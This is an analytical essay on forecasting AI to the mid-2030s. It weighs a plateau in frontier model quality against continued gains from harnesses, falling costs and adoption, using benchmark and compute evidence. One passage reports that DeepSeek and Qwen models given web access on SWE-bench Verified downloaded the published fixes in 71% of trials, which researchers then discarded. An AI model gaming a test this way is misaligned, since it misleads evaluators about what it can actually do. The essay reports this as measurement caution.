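# Forecasting AI a decade ahead: a plateau in model quality and continued growth in the systems built around models

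## The forecast and the terms needed to test it

Most forecasts about artificial intelligence concern how capable the best models will become. One forecast for the decade to the mid-2030s is that the best models will soon stop getting much better, while the software around them, the tools they can use, cheap computing and users' habits will keep developing for years. Some researchers and people who build products on models have argued for parts of it. Others think it is badly wrong and expect the models to improve faster than before.

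The models are mostly language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In training, a computer runs the model on enormous quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the output. The developer then fixes the parameters. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. For about ten years, the standard way to make a better model was scaling, which means using more parameters, data and computing power in training. IBM's *What’s next for AI?* dates a change in approach to 2025, when the large American developers turned to models that reason at length before they answer. Part of the improvement in these models comes from computing power used at inference.

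A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. People rarely use a model on its own. Software called the harness feeds the model its inputs, runs its tool calls (such as a web search or a command on a computer), manages its memory and controls when it stops. A system is the model together with its harness, tools, data connections and users. Model quality means what the trained model can do in a fixed, minimal set-up, without special tools or software.

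### Four separate claims

In a form that evidence could refute, the forecast comes apart into four claims:

1. Frontier quality levels off. At some point before the mid-2030s the best available model, tested in the same minimal set-up each year, stops scoring higher, and its successors do not resume the climb. The claim fails if the models of 2035 are still setting clear records on tests with room left at the top.
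2. Harnesses and tools keep adding capability. Take one model, leave its parameters alone and give it next year's harness. If the claim is right, the model completes work that it could not complete before.
3. A fixed capability keeps getting cheaper and more local. Pick a level, for instance whatever the best model of 2026 could do, and follow what one finished piece of work at that level costs, and how small a machine can do it.
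4. Use keeps spreading, to more people and firms and to more of the work inside each firm.

Each of these claims can be true even if the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

If investors lose patience, a crash could make the first claim true without the second. It could end the large training runs, and with them the gains in frontier quality. It could also ruin the companies that write harnesses, stop the building of data centres that would have made inference cheaper, and lead customers to cancel their trials. At the 2026 Cerebral Valley AI Summit, an industry gathering, 80% of respondents to a poll by the organisers' newsletter, Newcomer, thought that the AI industry was in a bubble.

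Use of AI can also grow without any change in models, harnesses or prices. *Looking ahead in AI*, from a newsletter by people who build AI applications (The AI Frontier), describes a Fortune 500 company that was finishing an 18-month trial of Glean, a product that began as search over a company's internal documents. The company planned to build applications on top of Glean for nearly everything it did, but had hardly started on any of them. A company moving at this pace would keep increasing its use of AI for years even if all three stayed as they are today.

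Costs can fall whether or not the best models are improving. According to IBM, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that matched Western systems with roughly a tenth of the training computation, and an IBM researcher, Kush Varshney, says that small models can now equal or beat much larger ones. IBM sells small models, however, and training computation is only an indirect guide to what a user pays. If both statements are right, they support the third claim but are not evidence for or against the first, because reaching a given level of quality at lower cost doesn't show whether models can go higher. Engineers could also use better harnesses to get more out of each model every year while the models themselves improve, prices stay high and only a few specialists ever use the result.

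The claims affect one another in ways that are hard to predict. A plateau in model quality might help people who write harnesses, because new models would no longer make much of their work redundant. It might also hurt them, if the harness they want to write needs a more reliable model than any available.

### How researchers measure capability

The usual instrument is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. SWE-bench Verified consists of real faults in software projects that the model has to repair. Every benchmark has a maximum score, which limits its useful life. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in a single year, leaving little room for further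 gains. When the best models all score so high that a test can no longer rank them, the test has reached saturation, and its scores level off whether or not the models are still improving.

Two measures go some way round this problem. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a collection of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve to the results:

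$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and $\beta$ describes how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon, read from the same curve, is shorter. The name is slightly misleading, because a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person four hours, but it may finish them in minutes. The scale has no maximum, but once a model completes most of the longest tasks in the collection, METR can tell little about how much further its horizon extends.

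The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number per model. It uses a curve of the same shape. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ a number for how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch estimates all of these together from a large table of scores. Because the models in the table overlap in the tests they have taken, the method can compare an old model that only ever sat easy tests with a new one that only sat hard ones. The index can therefore keep rising after any one benchmark saturates, as long as somebody keeps writing harder benchmarks. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary. It makes no sense to say that one model has twice the capability of another,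 and what a forecaster can usefully read from the index is the rate of change.

### Three things that people call a plateau

From here on, "plateau" means only that growth on a measure falls to nearly zero and stays there, although the measure has not reached its maximum. The first claim is true only if this happens. A few months without a record are not enough, because new models arrive in jumps and such gaps are normal.

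Much talk of plateaus is about a slowdown, where growth continues at a lower rate. A score that used to gain ten points a year and now gains four will still be forty points higher after a decade, and anyone who planned for a plateau will be wrong by that amount. A disappointing release or two supports the claim that progress has slowed much better than the claim that it has stopped.

Users can also stop noticing improvements because the model already does what they ask of it. The AI Frontier contrasts two jobs that a company might give a model. One is to summarise the transcript of a sales call and perhaps update a customer record. The other is to investigate errors in running software, which requires understanding several connected systems. Someone with the first job may see no difference in their own work between this year's model and next year's, while someone with the second may notice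 every release. Whether a model is "good enough" therefore depends on the task and the user, and models can keep improving long after some users stop noticing. But if most paid work turns out to be like the first job, demand for better models could weaken while the models still have much room to improve.

A fourth observation is often confused with these. Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault, co-chairs of the AI Index, write that the leading models are now nearly indistinguishable from one another. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the same survey, reports that the top 15 models score within as little as 3 percentage points of each other on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. The gap between models at one moment can be this small whether they are all improving quickly or not at all.

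### Who expects a plateau, and who denies it

The closest thing to an institutional statement of the forecast is *AI Goes Mainstream*, published on 10 November 2026. It is the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which runs from the same Stanford institute and convenes a panel of experts every five years. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chaired the 12-person panel. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the report's twelve takeaways. According to the first takeaway, scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is running into data and compute constraints, which shifts the frontier towards reasoning and computation at inference. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) adds that new high-quality data is running short,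 compute for frontier models costs too much, and the panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

This is weaker than the first claim, because the panel judges only one method of improving models and lists the methods that should take over. Better algorithms and longer reasoning also raise quality. The main question is how far they can raise it without more data and compute, and the takeaway doesn't answer it. The mention of smaller models is more relevant to the third claim, about cost.

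The panel also acknowledged that it could be wrong. Its last takeaway is that few people predicted five years ago where AI would be today, and that the next five years should be just as surprising if the current pace is sustained. Its first takeaway gives a reason the pace might not be sustained, but the previous panel's mistake is a reason not to read too much into the constraints. According to SVVN's *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford*, a Vietnamese news account, the 2021 panel expected AI to have trouble developing common-sense reasoning, and large language models such as ChatGPT then proved it wrong.

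Statements that scaling is finished are not new either. In November 2024 the Taipei Times (2024) carried a commentary on remarks by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who helped make the case for ever larger models. He had told Reuters that the approach had levelled off, and he called the 2010s "the age of scaling". In 2025, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline. This shows that a method can run into trouble without measured capability stalling, though one episode does not settle the matter.

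People who build on models tend to talk less about limits than about where the work now lies. Some time after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, The AI Frontier judged that models were changing more slowly and that more innovation would therefore happen in applications. This is a slowdown in the sense above, but The AI Frontier hedged even that, writing that "we really don't know where models are going to go" and that the boom had begun with improvements nobody expected.

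A year later, some founders reached similar practical conclusions without claiming there was a ceiling. Newcomer's *13 Videos from CVAI* summarizes talks from the same 2026 summit. In one, Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web-software company Vercel, describes firms that cut their bills by mixing small, large and open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run). In another, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin argues for a world of many moderately capable models that handle work like insurance claims and accounting. His new company, River AI, lets businesses train such models further and run them on their own hardware. A July 2026 essay on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, *AI进入下半场* ("AI enters its second half"), says the contest has moved from training the strongest model to turning models into something stable and reliable, though it acknowledges in passing that models are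 still getting stronger.

All of this is decent evidence about what customers want now, but it is thin evidence about the frontier in 2036. The founders also have an interest in the answer, since their products become more valuable if the very best model matters less.

The AI Index of April 2026 denies a plateau most directly. Its first takeaway opens, "AI capability is not plateauing. It is accelerating and reaching more people than ever." Its evidence against a plateau is good for the period it covers. Besides the coding result, *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that success on Terminal-Bench, a test in which AI agents carry out tasks on a computer, rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3%. The claim of acceleration is harder to justify, because a big gain within one year does not show that gains are getting bigger from year to year. The Index's co-chairs also warn that benchmarks are saturating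 and that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report. An agent's score also depends on its harness, so some of the Terminal-Bench gain may support the second claim instead.

The same takeaway then cites adoption by 88% of organisations, which is evidence for the fourth claim but not for whether capability has levelled off. The figure also doesn't show how far most of those organisations have got with AI. Deployment of AI agents is still in single digits across nearly all business functions.

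The two Stanford publications contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. The AI Index reports past scores, mostly from 2025, while the AI100 panel examines the supply of data and compute to consider what comes next. Scores can keep rising for some time after one input becomes scarce if developers find another. Neither publication forecasts as far ahead as the mid-2030s.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the opposite of a plateau. Its November 2026 update, listed in the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and build better successors, which then do the research faster still. On this view, AI models would increasingly produce the algorithms that the AI100 panel is counting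 on, and a shortage of data or human researchers would slow progress much less than it does now.

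## How to tell a better model from a better system around it

An AI agent is a model that a harness runs in a loop, so that the model can take actions and see their results. If this year's agent scores higher than last year's, the gain may come from the model, from the harness, or from how well the two fit together. The forecast's first two claims concern different parts of that gain, so testing them requires separating those parts.

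The basic method needs four runs on the same tasks:

1. Run the old model in the old harness.
2. Leave the model's parameters (engineers also call them weights) exactly as they are, and run it in the new harness. The difference from the first run is what the new harness adds to the old model.
3. Go back to the old harness and put the new model in it. The difference from the first run is what the new model adds without new software.
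4. Run the new model in the new harness.

Leaderboards rarely contain all four. Liu and Han (2026) point out in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that leaderboards mix harnesses, so a ranking of models also reflects the harnesses that submitters chose. The method also needs repeat runs. In earlier work that Liu and Han cite, scores from ten runs of the same set-up on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points, so a 3-point gain from a new harness could easily be chance.

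### What a harness contains

Many researchers call the harness a scaffold, as does *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of agents across many benchmarks. The parts of the harness raise scores in different ways.

Tools give a model abilities it lacks on its own. A model that can run code can do exact arithmetic, and one with a search engine can look up events that happened after its training data ends. Tools can also raise a score without making the system better at the work. In early runs on SWE-bench Verified, Liu and Han let the models use the web, and the models from DeepSeek and Qwen downloaded the published fix in 71% of trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked network access.

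Memory matters on long jobs because they produce more text than a model can read at once (its context window). A crude harness drops the oldest text or stops. A better one has the model write a summary and continue from that, which developers call compaction, or keeps notes that the model can search later. The effect is largest when the window is small. Liu and Han cite a study in which a memory package nearly doubled a small model's score with a window of 20,000 tokens (word fragments).

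Retries help mostly in combination with checking. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the attempts are independent and the harness can recognise a correct result, then $k$ attempts succeed with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 30% of the time reaches about 66% with three independent attempts if the system around it can check which results are correct. Without that check, the system has to pick one of the three results at random, and the rate stays at 30%. For software, the check can be a set of automatic tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on a competition in abstract puzzles, describes a more elaborate version called the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution, gets feedback and revises it. Some contestants built these loops around commercial models without access to the models' parameters.

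A harness can also save time by running several agents at once, each with part of the job and a fresh context window, and catch some errors by having one agent check another's work. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the formula above overstates the gain from using several.

Sometimes the harness has a fault. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, the coding harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than two others. Liu and Han link this gap to OpenCode not letting the model continue answers that hit a length limit.

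### Dividing the credit

Suppose the four runs gave these scores (the numbers are invented):

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 35% |
| New model | 50% | 80% |

The new harness adds 15 points with the old model and 30 with the new one. The new model adds 30 points in the old harness and 45 in the new one. Upgrading both adds 60 points. Someone who upgrades the harness first would credit it with 15 of those points, and someone who upgrades the model first would credit the harness with 30.

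A common way out is to average the two orders:

$$\text{harness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(35-20)+(80-50)\big] = 22.5$$

$$\text{model} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(50-20)+(80-35)\big] = 37.5$$

The two credits add up to the full 60 points. Averaging in this way is the simplest case of the Shapley value from game theory. On their own, the two upgrades would add 15 and 30 points, and the other 15 appear only when the new model and the new harness are used together. Averaging gives each upgrade half of those 15 points by convention, since the data don't determine how to divide them.

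With more than two models and harnesses, researchers usually split the variance of the scores instead. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of models on medical tasks, divides it into the model, the harness, their interaction and variation between repeated runs. The harness share is then

$$\frac{SS_H + SS_{MH}}{SS_T}$$

where $SS_H$ is the variation due to the harness, $SS_{MH}$ the interaction and $SS_T$ the total. For the invented table this comes to about 29%, whereas the averaging method gave the harness 37.5% of the gain. Both calculations are correct. Variance uses squared differences, so the larger factor gets more weight, and a reader who sees "the harness explains 29%" in one study and "37.5%" in another may be looking at identical results.

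### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The best-known fixed-model comparison dates from September 2026 and uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal without instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explained the scoring when the ARC Prize foundation launched the benchmark in March. To score each level, divide the number of human actions by the number of model actions and square the result, up to a maximum of 1. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, so one that forgets what it has already tried and repeats it scores much lower.

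ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's new model in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every provider. It passes on the notes that the model chooses to keep, but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts:

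| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter and the same weights, and the higher-scoring run cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total. The gap in scores might have been wider on a harder test, because the Provider Adapter score was only 0.1 points below the maximum.

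ARC Prize concluded that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under equal, minimal conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize promised to publish both scores from then on. It called Astra a step change in frontier capability but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", since the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

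OpenAI drew the bolder conclusion in *GPT-6 Astra*, writing that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". It explains in a footnote that the harness changes two settings to match real use better and does not specifically target the benchmark. That defence has some force, because any developer can switch on retained reasoning and compaction for any task. By contrast, The Decoder reported that in March, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had scored 97.1% on one familiar game with a harness that people had written by hand for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Even so, OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run in the Standard harness. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes, the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%.

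The 62.7% is the figure for model quality. Comparing Standard scores over time shows how much the models themselves improved. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the best Standard score was below 1% in March and 7.8% in early July, before Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month.

Available figures nearly fill in the table of four runs for Sol and Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, but the other figures come from a semi-private set. If the two settings had also added 25 points there, Sol would have reached about 33%, and if they had roughly tripled its 7.8%, about 23%. If we average the two orders of changing the model and the harness, the new model accounts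 for 61 or 66 of the 92 points between Sol's lowest score and Astra's highest. By this rough estimate, about two thirds or more of the gain came from the new model, and much of the rest came from the harness.

After September the benchmark became less useful for this purpose. ARC Prize's *Results*, as of November 2026, lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which can only be a Provider Adapter score, and models from Google and Anthropic above 97%. The table has only one column for ARC-AGI-3, so readers can't use it to separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

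### Comparisons of many models in many harnesses

Studies that test several models in each of several harnesses mostly find smaller harness effects than ARC Prize did. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, with 900 attempts for each pairing. Average scores ranged from 18.8% to 62.5% across models, but only from 42.9% to 45.2% across harnesses. Koc works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses, but OpenClaw came first by only a hundredth of a point.

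Other studies also find that scores vary more between models than between harnesses. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, finds harness effects between −0.7 and +0.6 points, while model averages span 27.2 points. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fits one statistical model to scores from many benchmarks. On the raw score scale, the gap between the best and worst AI model is 0.451, about five times the gap of 0.087 between the best and worst harness.

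Harnesses affect individual models more than these averages suggest, because a harness that raises one model's score can lower another's, and the effects largely cancel in an average over models. In ShellBench, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 53.2% in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and 64.7% in Hermes. Muse Wonder Full ranged from 38.1% to 56.0% across harnesses. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 7.6 points in ShellBench and 8.6 points in *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, where the largest gap was 15.4 points.

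Liu and Han found the same with seven models in three coding harnesses. The simplest harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single command-line tool and no memory management. OpenCode, which did badly with one Qwen model, beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Yet averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on 445 tasks. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and rerunning the same harness changed the same share.

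A pairing of model and harness may also score higher or lower for reasons that have little to do with ability. One ShellBench task asks the model to choose a restaurant and name the files it based the choice on. The models picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but 331 attempts failed only because the answer did not name the files. GPT-6.1 Sol failed for this reason in eight of nine attempts in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, and in one of nine in OpenClaw.

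*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with three models and three harnesses, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models, and changing the harness reversed the order of two models in six of nine comparisons. Much of the disagreement arises because the three models were almost equal. The variance between them was only 2.37 squared points, a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so even a moderate harness effect would be large by comparison. The three best models on ShellBench are also close, differing by 1.1 points on average, much less than the 11.5 points by which GPT-6.1 Sol's score changes with the harness.

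So someone choosing among this month's best models may have more to gain from the harness, but when models of different generations are compared, most of the difference comes from the models. A ten-year forecast is about the second comparison. But these studies compare harnesses of about the same date, so they can't be used to measure how much harnesses have improved since 2023 or how much a 2030 harness would add. The small differences among competing 2026 products suggest only that these products now provide much the same essentials. ARC Prize's Standard harness leaves out one of these, the memory of earlier reasoning, which is probably why removing or restoring it changed the score so much.

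Liu and Han cite a study that comes closest to a comparison over time. Across 35 consecutive releases of one harness, a fixed model showed no significant gain, and its token use nearly doubled. This is only weak evidence against steady improvement, because the releases may span little time. Liu and Han also mention that popular harnesses have more than two releases a day, and at that pace 35 releases would cover less than three weeks.

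### Compute-equivalent gain

Percentage points on one benchmark do not translate into points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common currency, the compute-equivalent gain. It states how much more training computation would have improved the model as much as the add-on did. If $P(C)$ is the score of a model trained with computation $C$, and $P^{+}(C)$ its score with the add-on, the gain is the number $G$ for which

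$$P^{+}(C) = P(G \cdot C)$$

If a web browser raises a model's score from 40% to 55%, and a model trained with ten times the computation would also have scored 55%, the browser's gain is 10.

Davidson and colleagues applied this to published results for five kinds of improvement: tools, prompting methods, scaffolding, selection among several solutions, and generation of training data. Most improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. The fine-tuning involved typically took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. They ran no experiments of their own, and the models they surveyed are now several generations old. Their list also includes changes to the model as well as the harness. Fine-tuning a model to use a browser, or training it on generated data, changes its weights, so a fixed-model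 comparison would count the result as a new model.

The measure has a property that matters for a forecast of a plateau. Suppose scores rise by $s$ points for every tenfold increase in training computation. An add-on worth $\Delta$ points then has a gain of

$$G = 10^{\Delta / s}$$

With $\Delta = 15$ and $s = 15$, the compute-equivalent gain is 10. If scaling becomes less effective and $s$ falls to 5, the same 15 points give a gain of 1,000, although the add-on is no better than before. At a true plateau, $s$ is zero, and no amount of extra training computation would match the add-on. A rising compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean that harnesses are improving or that scaling is becoming less effective, and telling which requires the score in points.

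### Reasoning at run time

Models that reason at length before answering are hard to place on either side of the division between model and system. Training puts the ability to reason into the weights, but each use of it takes extra tokens, and the user can often choose how many. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* deals with this by plotting one model at several reasoning levels and connecting the points with a line. The lines typically flatten as reasoning time grows.

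Comparisons should also control for the amount of reasoning, a third variable alongside the model and the harness. If two models in the same harness use the same number of tokens and one scores higher, that one is the better model. If a single model scores higher because it uses more tokens, neither the model nor the harness has improved, and the gain comes from paying for more computation. Matching the names of effort settings is not enough, since one developer's "high" may be quite different from another's. Koc and colleagues treat effort levels as comparable only within a single model.

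The effect of reasoning effort also depends on the harness. Astra's score varied by 45 points across effort settings in the Standard harness, but by only about 3 in the Provider Adapter, partly because scores near 100% have little room to vary. OpenAI gives another reason in its account of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to work out the game again at every move because its earlier reasoning was gone. Some of the apparent benefit of more reasoning probably came from making up for this missing memory.

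Record scores alone therefore can't rule out a plateau in model quality. Developers could keep setting records for some years by using more tokens on each task, even if their models no longer improved when given the same number of tokens. The AI100 panel expects progress to shift towards this kind of computation, which would count as an improvement in the models only if the models achieved more per token.

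### Models trained inside their harness

A fixed harness is meant to make comparisons between models fair, but this is harder when developers train models with particular software in mind. OpenAI says that it trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, the same features it uses in its products, and recommends that evaluators switch them on. On this view, the Standard harness tests the model in conditions it wasn't trained for, rather than isolating the model's own ability. ARC Prize replies, reasonably, that untrained people solve the games without special arrangements.

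Neither side is obviously right, but it is possible to measure how much a model's score depends on the harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points in another, while the scores of models without that tuning varied far less. Commercial models seem to lose less when the harness changes. In ShellBench, only two of the six OpenAI and Anthropic models got their highest scores in their own maker's harness. However, all three OpenAI models got their lowest scores in Anthropic's.

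Developers also release new models and changes to the systems around them together. With Astra, OpenAI introduced a new way for Codex to keep notes and search earlier context windows, and it updated Codex to speed up computer use. OpenAI says the combination finishes tasks 1.9 times faster than the earlier product. We can't tell from this figure how much the model or the changes to Codex contributed.

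*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a case study of a benchmark on reproducing scientific results, concludes that model and scaffold effects are "not cleanly separable". Its evidence covers how models work as well as how they score. Opus 4.5 used its vision to read results 3% of the time in Claude Code and 62% of the time in another harness, so the harness changed the model's method even though the weights were the same. This doesn't invalidate the four runs, but it does mean that a model's score in one harness is a poor measure of the model, and that evaluations should report the interaction between model and harness instead of averaging over it.

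### Whether new models absorb the harness

It may be a mistake to forecast models and harnesses separately if each new model takes over work that harnesses used to do. Users once had to tell a model to reason step by step, and developers then trained models to do it unprompted. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize expects the best ideas from today's harnesses to move into models in the same way. Liu and Han cite a study in which capable models did as well with a single command-line tool as with richer sets of tools. When ARC Prize let Astra run code during the games, the model wrote its own board readers, search programs and planners, which a human engineer would once have had to supply.

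If absorption were the only effect, stronger models should gain less from a good harness. The evidence is mixed. Retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score by 25 points and the stronger Astra's by 37. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses. When the pass mark was 0.8, better models' scores varied less between harnesses (a correlation of −0.73), but when a pass required full credit, the relation disappeared (+0.16). A strong model may get most of a task right in any harness but still need a suitable one to get everything right.

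There is also a limit to how much of the surrounding system training can build into a model. A model can learn when to plan and how to write useful notes, but however good it is, storage for the notes, permission to open a company's database and an independent test of the result have to come from outside.

Suppose absorption had let the new model in the invented example score 80% in both harnesses. The averaged credit for the harness would fall from 22.5 points to 7.5 and the model's would rise from 37.5 to 52.5, while the finished system would still score 80%. This makes absorption a good objection to forecasts of how much each part will contribute, and to adding up two separate forecasts. It is a much weaker objection to the first two claims, because each concerns what happens when the other part stays fixed. If model quality did level off, absorption would slow down too, and fixed-model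 comparisons would become a better guide to future systems than they are now.

A researcher could start such a comparison today. A developer may withdraw a commercial model, but an open-weight model from 2026 will still be available in 2036, and anyone could run it each year in the newest harnesses. The opposite test, running each year's new models in the harnesses of 2026, is harder to interpret because old software may suit new models increasingly badly and make progress look slower than it is. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) gives a reason to use several harnesses in this second test, since the ranking of models can depend on the harness. On a scale where 1 means that the models rank in the same order in different harnesses, one benchmark scored 0.85 and another only 0.15, though the second figure is very uncertain.

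## What raises frontier quality and what could stop it

To make a better model, a developer needs more or better training compute, preliminary experiments, algorithms and data, as well as money for chips and electricity to run them. If these inputs stopped growing and nothing replaced them, model quality would level off. Anyone who expects a plateau should therefore be able to name the input that will run short.

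### Why extra compute adds less and less

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, the unit researchers use to count compute.

During training, a language model predicts the next piece of a text, and a number called the loss measures how far off its predictions are. When researchers train the same kind of model with different amounts of compute $C$, the loss $L$ follows a smooth curve, which they call a scaling law:

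$$L(C) = L_0 + kC^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L_0$ is the lowest loss any model can reach, because text is never fully predictable, and $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to the data. The exponent $\alpha$ is small. If it were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of the loss above $L_0$. The next tenfold increase would remove 11% of what was left and require ten times as much additional compute as the first.

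An older example comes from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. CSET estimated that a billion dollars would bring this to 80%, and a trillion only to 90%. Part of this flattening occurs because pass rates can't exceed 100%. The failure rate would still fall by about a fifth for every tenfold increase in budget, from 25% at $100 million to 20% at $1 billion and 10% at $1 trillion. CSET adds that record pass rates were already higher than these estimates because users had found better ways to apply existing models.

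Diminishing returns do not produce a plateau as long as developers keep multiplying their compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compared scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with training compute across many models and found roughly

$$\text{ECI} = a + 6.5 \ln C$$

Doubling compute then adds about 4.5 points, whether the developer goes from one unit to two or from a thousand to two thousand. If compute grows by a constant factor every year, so that $C = C_0e^{gt}$, the index rises linearly, by $6.5g$ points a year. The logarithm already includes the diminishing returns, and exponential growth in compute cancels them.

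If compute instead grew by a constant amount each year, the gains would shrink. Going from one unit to two adds 4.5 points, but going from ten to eleven adds only 0.6, so within a decade the curve would look much like a plateau. When quality levels off therefore depends on how long developers can keep multiplying the inputs.

### Training compute

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by nearly ten million. Developers achieved this growth by using more chips at once, buying better chips and training for longer.

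Training time will probably reach its limit first. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. On the current trend, frontier runs will reach nine months around 2027, give or take two years. If runs stopped lengthening, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster.

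Putting enough chips in one place is also getting harder. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, about two and a half times as much in a little over a year. A developer who wants fivefold growth will therefore have to spread training over several sites.

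Developers can also move compute from one stage of training to another. A model first learns from text (pre-training) and then goes through post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Developers were getting very large gains from post-training, which still used only a small part of total training compute, so they put their limited compute there.

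Developers can increase post-training compute quickly only while it is a small share of total training compute. If post-training takes 5% of the total, using ten times as much raises the total by 45%. If it takes half, using ten times as much raises the total to 5.5 times what it was. Epoch judged that post-training compute could not keep growing at its early rate for much more than a year. GPT-5 improved frontier quality without a larger training run, but a developer can't repeat that every year.

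### Experiments and algorithms

Most research compute goes to experiments rather than to models that the public uses. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs in 2024 and 90% for experiments. In these experiments, researchers test changes to a model's design, training method or data mix, and keep the changes that work.

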